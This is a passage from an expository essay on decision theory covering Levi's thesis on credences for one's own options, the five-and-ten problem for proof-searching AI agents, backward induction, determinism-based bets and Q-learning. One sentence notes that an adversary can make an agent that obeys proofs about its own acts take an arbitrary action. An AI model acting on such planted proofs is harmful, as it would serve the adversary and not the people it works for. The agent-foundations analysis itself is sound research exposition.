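The strong thesis makes the ratio formula unusable for every option, because there is no P(A) to divide by. Levi accepts this and scores options by the conditional probabilities of their consequences, without giving the options probabilities. He also concludes that Newcomb's problem is not a proper decision problem. Suppose 99 per cent of the predictor's forecasts of each kind are right, and the agent thinks with probability q that he forecast one box. Her probability of taking one box is then .99q + .01(1 − q), but the strong thesis rules out any probability for her own options.

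Levi's main argument uses bets. Suppose the diner prefers red wine to white, and someone offers him a ticket that pays $10 if he orders red. He can win the $10 by ordering what he wants anyway, so he should buy the ticket at any price up to $10. If we measure his degree of belief by what he would pay, he is certain that he will order red. Ordering white is then no longer a serious possibility, so by the weak thesis he has only one option. If this always happened, agents would never need rules for choosing, so Levi rejects the idea that agents assign probabilities to the options they are choosing between.

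Hájek replies that betting is a bad measure of confidence here because the bet changes the chance of the event. He is highly confident that he will fall asleep tonight, but if he stood to win a million dollars by doing so, he would lie awake. He also points out that someone who is certain she won't order white wine is still able to order it, and that she can be certain she will choose rationally while still working out which choice is rational.

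Spohn also argues that an agent's probabilities for her own options are useless, because she picks the act she likes most, however likely she is to pick it. Hájek answers that they have uses. In Brian Skyrms's model of deliberation, for example, an agent starts with probabilities for her options, calculates the options' expected utilities, and raises the probability of any option with a higher expected utility than her present state of indecision. She repeats this until one option has a probability of almost 1.

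The strong thesis also has awkward consequences for other beliefs. Hájek imagines choosing between a holiday in Italy and one in Iraq, where his wife will worry if and only if he goes to Iraq. If he can't have a probability for going to Iraq, he can't have one for her worrying either.

Liu and Price (2019), in *Heart of DARCness*, reply that gaps of this kind are common. Suppose Miss Marple was 75 per cent sure at breakfast that the butler did it. At lunch she found new evidence, and she is still thinking about it. Reporting her present confidence as 75 per cent would be misleading, and she has no new figure yet. Liu and Price think a deliberating agent is in a similar position regarding her own act.

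Liu and Price also give a deeper reason. When someone asks whether you believe it is raining, you think about the weather, not your state of mind. Similarly, when a guest house owner asks whether you will have toast today, you answer by deciding. If she then asks whether you *expect* to order toast today, she seems to be repeating the question. Liu and Price concede that a phone in your pocket could predict your order from your past breakfasts while you decide, but they say that whether this counts as your own prediction depends on what we mean by an agent.

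Joyce rejects Levi's thesis but agrees with much of what motivates it. He thinks an agent's beliefs about her own decisions help cause her to act and are self-fulfilling. If believing she will decide on red makes it true, she may believe it whatever her past orders suggest. But he calls it a fallacy to reason "I am likely to do this, so I should". Liu and Price (2019), in *Ramsey and Joyce on Deliberation and Prediction*, conclude that Joyce and Ramsey differ mainly in terminology, since Joyce counts a forming intention as a belief and Ramsey does not. Fernandes (2016), in *A Deliberative Account of Causation*, objects that Joyce's view depends on an unexplained ability to believe things at will.

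Hájek seems right that people can have probabilities for their own choices, since the diner thinks he is more likely to order wine than petrol. But Joyce and Levi agree that an option's probability is no reason for or against taking it. A good scoring method should therefore give the petrol the same score whether the diner thinks he has a 10 per cent chance of drinking it, no chance, or no definite chance, but the ratio formula can't do this.

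### The five-and-ten problem

A computer program can also become certain that it will reject an option. MIRI, a research institute that works on AI safety, illustrates the difficulty with a choice between a $5 bill and a $10 bill. *Embedded Agency* (2019), by Abram Demski and Scott Garrabrant, describes a program that makes this choice by searching for proofs. It knows its own code and the rule for the payout, which is that it gets whatever it takes. It spends a limited time looking for a proof of a sentence of this form:

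"If I take the 5, I get x, and if I take the 10, I get y."

If it finds a proof with x greater than y, it takes the 5. Otherwise it takes the 10. One would expect it to take the 10, but *Embedded Agency* shows that it can take the 5. Let P be the sentence "if I take the 5, I get 5, and if I take the 10, I get 0". The argument has five steps:

1. Suppose that P has a proof short enough for the program to find.
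2. The program finds the proof. Since 5 is more than 0, it takes the 5.
3. It gets 5, so the first half of P is true. It doesn't take the 10, so the second half is true as a material conditional.
4. So if P is provable, P is true. The program's proof system can carry out this reasoning too.
5. By Löb's theorem, P is provable. The program finds the proof and takes the 5.

Löb's theorem, which Martin Löb published in 1955, concerns systems that can reason about their own proofs. To show that a sentence is provable, it is enough to prove it on the assumption that it is provable (nLab, *Löb's theorem*). Such a system can therefore prove "if P is provable, then P" only for sentences it can already prove, which is surprising because one might expect a reliable system to prove this for every sentence. The program has a time limit, so the argument needs a version of the theorem for proofs of limited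 length. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (2026) gives one, based on work by Andrew Critch.

The program proves nothing false. It rejects the 10 because it has proved "If I take the 10, I get 0", and that statement, read as a material conditional, is true because the program never takes the 10.

*Question/Issue with the 5/10 Problem* objects to a version of the example in which the program looks for a proof of one arbitrary sentence and acts only if it finds one. The order of the search does matter, because if the program looked first for proofs that favour the 10, the same kind of argument would lead it to take the 10. But Fallenstein (2013), in *The 5-and-10 problem and the tiling agents formalism*, reports that Vladimir Slepnev had built an example without this feature. His agent looks for a proof of what each act would yield and takes the act with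 the highest figure, and it can still go wrong.

Fallenstein traces the problem to the comparison of acts. An agent might instead take any act it can prove will bring at least $7. A vacuous conditional can't lead this agent to take the 5, because taking the 5 would make the if-clause true and the conditional false. Like Brutus in Russell's causal series, the agent needs a true belief only about the act it performs. The problem returns if the agent has a default act and looks for something better. If the default is to take the 10, the agent may prove that taking the 10 yields $1 and take the 5 instead.

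Self-fulfilling proofs can also be useful. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* discusses a program that cooperates in a prisoner's dilemma if it finds a short enough proof that the other player cooperates. When it plays a copy of itself, a proof that the copy cooperates would make both cooperate, and by Löb's theorem such a proof exists if the search is long enough. *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (2014) uses the logic of provability in this way to answer "what would they do if I did this". These answers are about another player's reply, though, rather than an act that the program itself will never perform, as in the five-and-ten problem.

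### Repairs and what they cost

Making the agent less certain of its situation isn't enough. *Embedded Agency* points out that an agent that is 95 per cent sure it faces the five-and-ten problem can still make the same mistake when it reasons about that case.

A more effective repair is forced exploration, which makes the agent take each act with some small probability. Many learning systems explore for a similar reason. A program that takes the $10 at least once in a hundred times can't be certain that it will reject it, and it will learn that taking it pays $10.

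Exploration makes the agent do things it has good reason to avoid. A program that took the 5 once in a hundred times would average $9.95, a small loss, but a diner who drank petrol at one dinner in a hundred would suffer far more harm. The results can also mislead. Suppose an agent in Newcomb's problem nearly always takes both boxes but occasionally takes one at random, and the predictor can't foresee those occasions. She will find the opaque box empty each time and learn that taking one box pays nothing. This is correct for a rare random act, but she doesn't learn what she would earn if she regularly took one box.

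Slepnev proposed a different repair, known as "playing chicken". Before the program compares payouts, it looks for a proof that it will *not* take a given act, and if it finds one, it takes that act. Suppose it could prove "if I take the 10, I get 0". From the payout rule it can also prove "if I take the 10, I get 10". Together these imply that it doesn't take the 10. If its first search is long enough to find this proof, it takes the 10, which makes the proof's conclusion false. A sound proof system never proves anything false, so the program can't prove "if I take the 10, I get 0".

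The rule in effect builds Levi's weak thesis into the program, because a program that follows it can't prove in advance that it will reject an option. Without the rule, someone else could exploit the program. *Achilles Heels for AGI/ASI via Decision Theoretic Adversaries* (2020) notes that an agent which obeys proofs about its own acts will take an arbitrary act if given a proof that it will, whether the proof comes from an adversary or from the agent itself.

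Playing chicken also has drawbacks. The program must do something terrible if it ever proves that it won't, so its safety depends on the proof system being sound. The rule also applies only when the agent has a proof. *Two Issues with Playing Chicken with the Universe* describes an agent that always pictures the number it is about to choose, so a brain scan can reveal that it will take the 5. Someone who sees the scan can be sure, without a formal proof, that the agent won't take the 10. If the agent sees the scan too, it may become just as sure, and the rule won't apply.

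*Asymptotic Decision Theory (Improved Writeup)* avoids forced exploration by giving the agent many hypotheses about what its acts lead to and letting it choose optimistically among them. This can fail if a button gives the agent an electric shock at every press. Some hypothesis always predicts that the next press will bring a lasting reward, so the agent keeps pressing no matter how many shocks it has received.

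### Positions that nobody reaches

In a game, a player's forecast for a rejected move depends on how other people would reply, even though those replies never happen if she doesn't make the move. Robert Aumann, in a passage that Bonanno quotes, writes that "you must consider what other people would do if you did something different".

Suppose Ann and Ben play a game in which Ann moves first, Ben second and Ann third. At each move, the player can stop the game or go on. Ann and Ben always receive equal payoffs.

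| How the game ends | Payoff to each player |
|---|---|
| Ann stops at the first move | 2 |
| Ben stops at the second move | 1 |
| Ann stops at the third move | 0 |
| Ann goes on at the third move | 3 |

Game theorists solve such games by backward induction, which starts from the last move. At the third move Ann would go on, because 3 is more than 0. Ben can foresee this at the second move, so he would go on and get 3 instead of 1. At the first move Ann can foresee both decisions, so she also goes on.

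Aumann proved in 1995 that players follow the backward solution if their rationality is common knowledge, meaning that both are rational, both know it, both know that they know it, and so on. By his definition, rational players are rational at every position, including those that nobody reaches. When we ask what Ben would do at the second move, we keep his knowledge that Ann is rational, so he expects her to go on at the third move, even if he could only have reached his position by her doing something he was sure she wouldn't do.

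Stalnaker disagreed and thought we should ask what Ben would believe if he were surprised. Suppose Ben expects Ann to stop at once. If she went on, he would take it as a sign that she chooses badly and that she would probably stop at the third move, leaving them both with nothing. He would therefore stop and take 1. Ann knows this, so she stops at the first move and gets 2. Both players are rational, and this can be common knowledge, because Ben would give up his good opinion of Ann only at a position they don't reach.

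The dispute is about what Ben would infer from Ann's move. If p is the probability that Ann would go on at the third move, Ben expects 3p from going on and 1 from stopping, so he should go on if p is more than a third. At the first move, if r is the probability that Ben would go on, Ann expects 3r + (1 − r) from going on and 2 from stopping, so she should go on if r is more than a half.

Joseph Halpern, a computer scientist, compared the two treatments in 2001 and found that each result is correct under its own definitions. Stalnaker's approach also leads to the backward solution if we assume that a surprising move doesn't change what players believe about later moves.

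Giving every move at least a small probability makes the ratio formula work at every position, but the right reply still depends on why players make surprising moves. Hájek mentions trembling-hand equilibrium, in which players may make a wrong move by accident. Suppose Ben expects players in Ann's position to stop at once, except that 1 in 10,000 goes on by accident and 1 in 1,000 is a habitual blunderer who goes on at the first move and would stop at the third. If Ann goes on, the chance that she is a blunderer is about .91, so the chance that she would go on at the third move is only about .09, and Ben should stop. If we swap the two frequencies, Ben should go on, and Ann, foreseeing this, should go on at the first move too.

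Levi thinks that if players can't have probabilities for their own choices, they also lack the common knowledge of rationality that Aumann used in earlier work on games. Bonanno accepts the similar consequence that an agent who hasn't yet chosen can't know that her choice will be rational.

### What an intervention can settle

A causal model lets the diner score the petrol without dividing by its probability, because he can intervene on his order. The apple juice no longer interferes, since the intervention doesn't change what the waiter poured. But the model must already contain a rule for what happens when someone drinks petrol. Applying the ratio formula to his own dinners would give him 0/0 again, so he has to get the rule from chemistry or from what happened to other people who swallowed petrol.

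An intervention also solves the simple five-and-ten problem. The payout rule is that the program gets what it takes. If we set its choice to 10, the payout is 10, and if we set it to 5, the payout is 5. The sentence "If I take the 10, I get 0" doesn't change these payouts, because it is a true statement about what the program does, not a payout rule.

This solution requires a clear boundary between the program and the rest of the world. *Some thoughts on "The Nature of Counterfactuals"* notes that if an AI's code is also in a public repository, the code can affect the world other than through the AI's output, and problems like Newcomb's can arise. Setting one machine's output doesn't change a predictor's forecast or any copies of the program. If the program instead supposes that its code returns 10 everywhere, it supposes a mathematical impossibility, as functional decision theory does, and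 a causal model of physical events doesn't specify what would follow.

In Ann's game, a causal model correctly shows that if she went on, Ben would see it and respond. To compute her score, she also needs a rule for how he would respond to a move he was certain she wouldn't make. Aumann and Stalnaker supply different rules. The arrow from her move to his reply is the same under both, so she can't tell from the arrow which rule is right. She has to know how Ben revises his beliefs when something surprises him.

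## Options ruled out by the past and the laws of nature

To score a move that she would never make, Ann had to know how Ben would revise his beliefs. If determinism is true, a related problem affects every option that anyone rejects. Determinism is the view that the laws of nature and the complete state of the world at any one time determine everything that happens at all other times. Suppose the commuter leaves work at four. The laws and the state of the world a million years ago already implied that she would, so there is no possible world with the same past and laws in which she stays until five. She doesn't know this in advance and can still deliberate. But it is unclear what sort of world she is thinking about when she asks what would happen if she stayed.

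### The past or the laws

Gallow, in *Causal Counterfactuals without Miracles or Backtracking*, presents the puzzle as a set of claims that all seem true. Applied to the commuter, they are:

- If she had stayed, no law of nature would have been violated.
- If she had stayed, the initial conditions of the universe would have been the same.
- If she had stayed, at least one thing would have been different.
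- If two things would have been true had she stayed, then anything they jointly imply would have been true as well.

Under determinism, the same initial conditions and unbroken laws imply everything that actually happened, including her leaving at four. So the claims can't all be true. Giving up the third would mean nothing depends on what people choose, and every option would get the same score.

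Lewis gives up the claim about laws. On his view, if the commuter had stayed, a small miracle just before her decision, such as an extra neuron firing, would have made her stay, as with Carroll's call. Other philosophers keep the laws and give up the claim about initial conditions. They accept that the past would have been different all the way back, though perhaps only in microscopic details. Russell's remark that different wishes imply a different past fits this answer.

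In a 1981 paper, "Are We Free to Break the Laws?", Lewis denied that his answer gives people the power to break laws of nature. He accepted that he was able to raise his hand when he did not, and that if he had raised it, something would have violated a law. But he did not think he was able to do anything that would itself violate a law or cause an event that did. Someone who could throw a stone faster than light would have that power. Raising a hand is an ordinary movement that violates no law, and it would not have caused the violation, which would have come before it.

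This may be enough to defend free will, but it does not settle how a person should choose. Someone might be able to do something that would require a miracle, and still be foolish to do it for a prize that only the miracle would bring.

### A bet on what the past determined

The philosopher Arif Ahmed devised a case in which causal decision theory seems to recommend that. In the version that *Causal Decision Theory is false* presents, Billy has written a proposition P on a slip of paper, and Suzie must take one of two bets on P.

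| | P is true | P is false |
|---|---|---|
| Bet 1 | Wins $10 | Loses $1 |
| Bet 2 | Wins $1 | Loses $10 |

Suzie must raise her hand to take Bet 1 or lower it to take Bet 2. P is the proposition that the state of the world on Christmas Day, 10 million BC, together with the actual laws of nature, determines that she lowers it. Suzie is sure that determinism is true and that Billy has described the bets correctly.

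Her choice can't affect what the world was like 10 million years before Christ. Suppose she holds the past fixed and gives P some probability p, whichever bet she considers. The causal scores are then:

U(Bet 1) = 10p − (1 − p) = 11p − 1

U(Bet 2) = p − 10(1 − p) = 11p − 10

Bet 1 scores 9 more whatever p is. A causal model gives the same result, because intervening on her hand does not change the past.

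But Suzie also knows that if she takes Bet 1, the past must have determined her to take it, so P is false and she loses $1. She likewise knows that if she takes Bet 2, P is true and she wins $1. Evidential decision theory therefore scores the bets at −1 and 1 and recommends Bet 2. *Causal Decision Theory is false* treats Bet 2 as the only sensible choice and concludes that causal decision theory is wrong.

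A causal decision theorist can reply that if Suzie takes Bet 2 and wins $1, she would have won $10 with Bet 1. Two-boxers make a similar argument in Newcomb's problem, but the predictor there sometimes errs, so a few people who take both boxes find the million. In Suzie's case, nobody can win $10 from Billy unless something violates a law of nature.

Wolfgang Schwarz disagrees with Ahmed's judgement about this case and objects to the informal wording of P. If the past *causes* Suzie to lower her hand, then she lowers it, so she could make P false by raising her hand. It is therefore not clear that P is outside her control. The exact wording avoids this difficulty because it makes P true in any world whose state on that distant Christmas Day would, under our laws, lead to a lowered hand, even if a miracle later makes Suzie raise her hand.

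### Adding a bet on the laws

*Decision-making under determinism* begins with a natural rule for comparing options, which is to hold fixed whatever we have no causal control over, including the laws of nature and what other people did yesterday. Elga (2021), in *Confession of a causal decision theorist*, uses two problems to show why an agent cannot always follow this rule.

In both problems, the agent has good evidence for a deterministic theory of physics, D, and must either raise her hand or keep it down. In the first problem, raising her hand counts as endorsing D, keeping it down counts as denying it, and she cares only about being right. It seems obvious that she should endorse D.

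The second is a kind of Newcomb's problem. Let H be the proposition that the state of the world at the first moment of 1900, together with D, implies that she raises her hand. Suppose she receives $1,000,000 if H is true, and another $1,000 if she keeps her hand down. She can't influence H, so causal decision theorists will say she should keep her hand down and collect the $1,000.

To see how the two verdicts conflict, suppose she is 90 per cent sure of D and thinks she is equally likely to raise her hand or not. If D is false, she thinks H is as likely as not, whatever she does. Her scores depend on what she holds fixed:

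| What she holds fixed | Endorse D | Deny D | Raise hand for money | Keep hand down for money |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The past | .45 | .55 | 500,000 | 501,000 |
| The laws | .90 | .10 | 950,000 | 51,000 |

The worlds where D is true and she keeps her hand down have a probability of .45. If she had raised her hand in one of them and the past had been the same, D would have been false. Supposing that she raises her hand therefore lowers the probability of D from .9 to .45, and so does supposing that she keeps it down. As a result, denying D looks better even though she is 90 per cent sure of it.

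If she holds the laws fixed instead, D keeps its probability of .9 and she endorses D. But D and a raised hand together imply H, so H is very probable if she raises her hand and very improbable if she doesn't. She therefore gives up the extra $1,000, as a one-boxer would.

She also can't hold both fixed. If D has probability .9 whatever she does, H must have a probability of at least .9 supposing she raises her hand, and at most .1 supposing she doesn't. Elga proves that this conflict arises whenever D is more probable than not. The proof covers every theory that scores an option by its expected value supposing the agent takes it, including evidential decision theory and the usual causal theories.

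Kment shows in *Decision, Causality, and Pre-Determination* that holding the laws fixed leads to the same problem in another case, though it may appeal to those who think Suzie should take Bet 2 and are happy to give up the $1,000 as well. Suppose the claim on Billy's slip is instead that yesterday's *actual* state of the world, combined with whatever the laws are, determines that Suzie lowers her hand. Whether this is true depends only on the laws. If she holds them fixed, Bet 1 again scores 9 more, and she is again certain to lose it.

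### Ignoring wins that need a miracle

Sandgren and Williamson (2020), in *Determinism, Counterfactuals, and Decision*, want to keep Lewis's theory but ignore some of its counterfactuals. They describe Simone, who is 99 per cent sure of a proposition about the past. A bet on it wins her a $10,000 car if it is true and loses her $10 if it is false. She also knows that if it is true, the past and the laws determine that she won't bet. If we hold the past fixed, the bet's expected value is .99 × 10,000 − .01 × 10, or about $9,900. But if she bets and no law is broken, the proposition is false and she loses $10.

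They accept that "if I were to bet, I would win a car" may be true, and that Simone may be able to bet. But they deny that this gives her a reason to bet, because she is certain that winning would violate the actual laws. Before scoring an option, the agent should set aside each of Lewis's dependency hypotheses under which taking that option would violate a law, then scale up the probabilities of the remaining hypotheses to sum to 1. For Suzie, this leaves a loss of $1 for Bet 1 and a gain of $1 for Bet 2, so she takes Bet 2. In an ordinary Newcomb's problem, no law prevents a person from taking both boxes when the opaque one is full, so the agent has nothing to set aside and still takes both.

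The theory depends heavily on what the agent is certain of. Suppose Suzie is only 99 per cent sure that P would determine her choice. If she may set aside a violation only when she is certain of it, she should take Bet 1. If high confidence is enough, she should take Bet 2, but then a tiny change in confidence near the threshold can change which bet she should take. Sandgren and Williamson leave open whether certainty is required.

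Kment's counterexample adds a coin to Suzie's problem. Someone tossed the coin yesterday, and it had a 60 per cent chance of landing tails. Raising her hand wins $1 if P is true or the coin landed heads. Lowering it wins $1 if P is true and the coin landed tails. If she raises her hand, P is false, so she wins only if the coin landed heads. If she lowers it, P is true, so she wins if the coin landed tails. She should lower it, because that gives her a 60 per cent chance of winning instead of 40 per cent.

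According to Kment, Sandgren and Williamson's theory tells her to raise it. Winning with a raised hand is lawful if the coin landed heads, so she can't set that outcome aside, and she goes on counting the cases where she would win because of P. If P has a probability of .5, raising scores .7 and lowering scores .3. (Setting aside dependency hypotheses instead of whole outcomes narrows the gap to about .57 against .43, but raising still wins.)

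The theory's defenders accept that it also fails to make an agent endorse a deterministic theory she believes. Their later paper, *Law-Abiding Causal Decision Theory*, offers two remedies. One is to include impossible worlds, where the agent acts differently even though the past and the laws are the same. The other is to describe the problem with rigid designators, expressions that refer to the same thing in every possible world.

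Other causal decision theorists say that Suzie does not face a real decision. Joyce argues that if each state of the world allows only one act, she can only find out which act it is. Sandgren and Williamson object that such agents still need advice. In one of their examples, option A1 loses $100 under one deterministic hypothesis and wins $200 under another, and both hypotheses determine that the agent takes A1. Option A2 pays $100 under a third hypothesis, which determines that the agent takes A2, and pays nothing under the other two. It seems plain that Barbara, who is almost certain of the first hypothesis, should take A2, and that Ian, who is almost certain of the second, should take A1.

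A related proposal is to score options only on the assumption that determinism is false, since the agent has a choice only in that case. Kment replies with an example in which the agent bets on whether determinism is true. Betting on it pays $1,000,000 if it is true and nothing if it is false. Betting against it loses $1,000,000 if it is true and wins $1 if it is false. Someone who ignored the deterministic cases would bet against determinism, risking $1,000,000 to win $1, however confident she was that it is true.

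### Keeping both the past and the laws

Gallow's solution is to reject the claim that if two things would have been true, then so would anything they jointly imply. We can then hold that if the commuter had stayed until five, both the initial conditions would have been the same and nothing would have violated a law. But it doesn't follow that she would have left at four.

The theory evaluates each counterfactual with a causal model that represents the relevant influences correctly. Suppose an agent is certain that there are no miracles. Bet A pays $10 if there is no miracle and nothing if there is one. Bet B pays $1 if there is no miracle and $11 if there is one. On Lewis's account, the bet that she doesn't take would have required a miracle. If she takes A, B would therefore have paid $11, and if she takes B, A would have paid nothing. B looks better either way, yet she knows it will pay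 only $1. Gallow uses this model instead:

choice → winnings ← miracle

No arrow runs from "choice" to "miracle", so when we change her choice, there is still no miracle. A scores 10 and B scores 1. A second model, with "initial conditions" in place of "miracle", gives the same scores for a similar bet on initial conditions that the agent already knows.

The two models can't be merged, because Gallow requires every combination of values in a model to be possible, and no possible world has the same initial conditions, no miracle and a different choice. Keeping them separate is also how the theory can escape Elga's proof, which assumes that a single probability function covers D, H and the agent's act. An agent with two models could hold D fixed for the bet on the laws and H fixed for the bet on the past.

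This seems reasonable when the prizes depend only on the initial conditions or only on whether a miracle occurs. If a prize depended on both, no model of this kind would contain everything the agent needed. Suzie's bet is also harder for the theory to handle than Gallow's own bet on the past. Gallow's agent knows what the initial conditions were, so she does well to hold them fixed, but Suzie doesn't know whether P is true. If her choice has no influence on P, Bet 1 will still be better by 9 in a model that holds P fixed.

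### Credences that move with the decision

Elga's proof also assumes that the agent has the same credences in both problems. Fusco (2023), in *Absolution of a Causal Decision Theorist*, argues that the agent's credences may differ by the time she acts. Learning what the prizes are can change what she expects to do, and therefore her view of what the laws and the past predicted.

In Fusco's example, an agent who lives in Hoboken can stay there or take a free bus to Secaucus. An excellent predictor has left $10 in Hoboken if he expected her to stay, or $15 in Secaucus if he expected her to go. If she is 75 per cent confident that he expected her to stay, staying scores .75 × 10 = 7.5 and going scores .25 × 15 = 3.75. But if she sets off for Secaucus, she becomes increasingly confident that he foresaw it, and the score for going approaches 15. Either choice can therefore look best once she has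 settled on it.

In a second problem, another predictor has paid $20 into her bank account if he expected her to stay, and $5 is waiting for her in Secaucus. Going is now better by $5 whatever she expects to do. An agent could begin both problems with the same credences, stay in the first and go in the second, and end with different credences. Fusco thinks Elga's agent can likewise become confident of H as she endorses D, but doubtful of H as she keeps her hand down for the $1,000.

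One might try to prevent this by having her face both of Elga's problems at once, with a single movement of her hand. Fusco answers that this creates a new problem, in which the prizes add up. If being right about D is worth $2,000, keeping her hand down is no longer better in every case, so causal decision theorists don't have to recommend it.

Fusco is right that the proof needs the same credences in both problems. But the agent must still score the option she is turning down. Suppose she is now almost certain that she will endorse D, and still 90 per cent sure that D is true. If we allow Lewis's miracles, then if she were to keep her hand down, the past would be the same and D would be false. Denying D would almost certainly be correct, so it scores about 1, while endorsing it scores only .9. Fusco grants for the sake of argument that endorsing D is right, and takes no position on whether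 the past or the laws would have been different. The shift in the agent's credences doesn't settle that question.

### When unaffected facts settle the act

Kment proposes that an agent should accept every fact that her decision does not causally affect, including facts about the past and the laws. She should then score each option on the assumption that these facts leave it possible. Let Poss be the claim that the unaffected facts leave option A possible, and Det the claim that they settle whether she does A. Kment shows that the score is then a mixture of news value, V, and Gibbard and Harper's utility, U:

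Score(A) = P(Det given Poss) × V(A given Det) + P(not Det given Poss) × U(A given not Det)

In Kment's theory, an agent who is certain that the past and the laws settle her act uses only the evidential part. So Suzie scores Bet 1 at −1 and Bet 2 at 1, and takes Bet 2. She also gets the coin case right. With the figures given above for Elga's problems, endorsing D scores about .82 and denying it .18. In the problem with money, raising her hand scores about 909,000 and keeping it down about 92,000. Kment's agent therefore endorses D, but she also raises her hand and gives up the $1,000.

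She does not always endorse the more probable theory. Suppose there is a 60 per cent chance that D is true and the past determines her to deny it, a 10 per cent chance that D is true and the past determines her to endorse it, and a 30 per cent chance that D is false and both acts are possible. She scores endorsing by ignoring the 60 per cent, where endorsing is impossible, which leaves .1/.4 = .25. She scores denying by ignoring the 10 per cent, where denying is impossible, which leaves .3/.9, or about .33. She should therefore deny D, although it is 70 per cent likely. Kment finds this plausible on reflection, but it conflicts with the judgement that made Elga's first problem seem easy.

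The theory also implies that the agent's choice in Newcomb's problem changes suddenly. If she is certain that the past gives one of her options a chance of .9999 but does not settle her choice, she uses the causal scores and takes both boxes. If she is certain that the past settles it, she uses the news values and takes only one. Kment replies that the scores depend on how probable a full box is *given that each option is possible*, and that this probability changes just as suddenly. That explains the change, but a chance of one in 10,000 still seems too small to matter so much.

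The consequences are even wider for convinced determinists, because they think the past and the laws of nature settle everything they do. If Cheryl is a determinist, Kment's theory implies that she should go by news value and not eat the banana, unless she has noticed her craving. It is hard to see why believing in determinism should affect whether she eats it.

### What the agent has to hold fixed

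Evidentialists can take Suzie's bet as a sign that an agent doesn't need a causal model of the options she rejects, since Suzie needs to know only that P is false given Bet 1 and true given Bet 2. But her bet is unusual because its prizes depend on a proposition that the laws tie directly to her own act. Conditional probabilities can still mislead when a common cause, such as Cheryl's deficiency, links act and outcome.

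The case does show that a list of what influences what can leave out information an agent needs. Suzie's choice influences neither the past nor the laws, so her causal model has no arrow from her hand to either. The usual rule is to hold fixed whatever the act does not influence, but she can't consistently hold both fixed at once. The intervention keeps P true while she raises her hand, and the diagram doesn't show that the resulting $10 would require a broken law.

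Most agents never need to settle the matter. The commuter would expect the same traffic at five whether a neuron had fired differently just before her decision or microscopic details had been different since the beginning of the universe. She can therefore compare the two drives using a model that leaves out her neurons and the early universe.

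## Agents that learn the value of actions by trying them

The commuter might not need a model of the traffic. If she has often driven home at four and at five, and has kept a running average of how well the evening went for each departure time, she can just compare the two averages. Reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which agents learn from rewards, makes this idea precise. Its best-known method is Q-learning, which Christopher Watkins introduced in his 1989 doctoral thesis. A Q-learning agent stores one score, called an action value, for each action in each situation.

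### The Q-learning update

The agent moves through a series of situations, or states. In each state it takes an action, receives a reward and arrives in another state. Q(s, a) is its estimate of the total future reward if it takes action a in state s and acts as well as possible afterwards. After every step it revises the score of the action it has just taken:

Q(s, a) ← (1 − α) × Q(s, a) + α × [r + γ × max_b Q(s′, b)]

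- s is the state the agent was in, and a is the action it took there.
- r is the reward it received, and s′ is the state it reached.
- max_b Q(s′, b) is the highest score it has stored for any action b in the new state.
- γ, the discount factor, is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how much a reward counts if it comes one step later.
- α, the learning rate, is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how far the score moves towards the new figure in square brackets.

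All other scores stay the same. In *Q-Learning*, Watkins and Dayan (1992) stress that the agent can learn to act optimally this way without building a map of its surroundings.

Taking the maximum lets the agent learn about a course of action it isn't following. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) points out that the update uses the best-scoring action in the new state, whatever the agent does there. Singh and colleagues describe this as learning from "hypothetical actions".

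Suppose a robot fetches drinks for its owner. It starts in a hall with two doors. The machine behind the left door sells tea, which the owner rates at 4, and coffee, which she rates at 10. The machine behind the right door sells soup, rated at 6, and water, rated at 2. The robot gets its reward when it buys a drink, and going through a door earns nothing. All scores start at zero and γ is 0.9. Nothing is random, so we can set α to 1, and each update then replaces the old score completely.

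| Trip | What the robot does | New score in the hall | New score in the room |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Right, then soup | Right: 0.9 × 0 = 0 | Soup: 6 |
| 2 | Right, then water | Right: 0.9 × 6 = 5.4 | Water: 2 |
| 3 | Left, then tea | Left: 0.9 × 0 = 0 | Tea: 4 |
| 4 | Left, then coffee | Left: 0.9 × 4 = 3.6 | Coffee: 10 |
| 5 | Left, then tea | Left: 0.9 × 10 = 9 | Tea: 4 |

On the second trip the robot buys water, but the score for going right rises to 5.4 because soup has the highest score in that room. SARSA, a related method, uses the score of the action the agent takes next. It would have left the score for going right at zero, since the robot was about to buy water, which had no score yet.

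After the fourth trip, going right scores 5.4 and going left scores 3.6. If the robot always took the action with the highest score, it would fetch soup every time. The fifth trip corrects the ranking, and from then on the robot goes left and buys coffee. It never goes right again, but its score of 5.4 for going right is correct, because the best drink on that side is worth 6 and comes one step later. The robot learned that score from trips through the right-hand door, whereas the program in the five-and-ten problem could "prove" that the $10 bill was worth nothing because it never took the bill.

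### Trying everything without limit

Watkins and Dayan proved that the scores converge to the correct ones with probability 1 under certain conditions. For a world with finitely many states and actions, *Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists them as follows:

- Rewards stay within fixed limits.
- The learning rates for each action in each state add up to infinity, but their squares have a finite sum.
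- The agent tries every action in every state infinitely often.

Learning rates of 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on meet the second condition. Because they add up to infinity, the agent can recover from any bad starting score, and because their squares have a finite sum, the effect of random noise dies away. *An Elementary Proof that Q-learning Converges Almost Surely* (2021) notes that the second condition implies the third, because the learning rates for an action can add up to infinity only if the agent keeps trying it.

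Watkins and Dayan admit that unlimited trials are a strong requirement, but they argue that no method could guarantee an optimal policy with fewer when results are random. After any finite number of trials, a good action might still have produced poor results by chance.

An agent can meet the requirement while taking bad actions more and more rarely. If it explores with probability 1/n on its nth visit to a state, its exploration rate shrinks to zero, but the expected number of explorations grows without limit. So a robot with this guarantee never completely stops going through the right-hand door. In practice, engineers eventually stop the learning and accept approximate scores.

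The proof also shows that a table of scores comes close to containing a model. Suppose the agent records each step on a card, with the state, action, reward and next state, and stacks the cards with the newest on top. The cards define a game. To take an action in a state, a player looks down from the top for a card with that state and action, then tosses a coin that lands heads with probability α. On heads, the player collects the reward on the card and moves to its next state, using only the cards below from then on. On tails, the player keeps looking. Watkins and Dayan show that the agent's scores are exactly the best achievable in this game, and that the game becomes more like the real world as the stack grows. The agent's scores are therefore correct for a model made of its own past, although it doesn't need to keep the cards.

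The theorem assumes that the agent stores its scores in a table. Large systems usually estimate them with a neural network instead, and Watkins had already shown that Q-learning may not converge correctly without a table.

### Why exploration gives causal scores

Cheryl stored a score of about −12 for a banana when she averaged over ordinary breakfasts, and about −4.2 when a coin flip decided for her. Schulte and Poupart argue in *Why Online Reinforcement Learning is Causal* (2024) that an agent learning from its own actions gets scores like the one from the coin flips.

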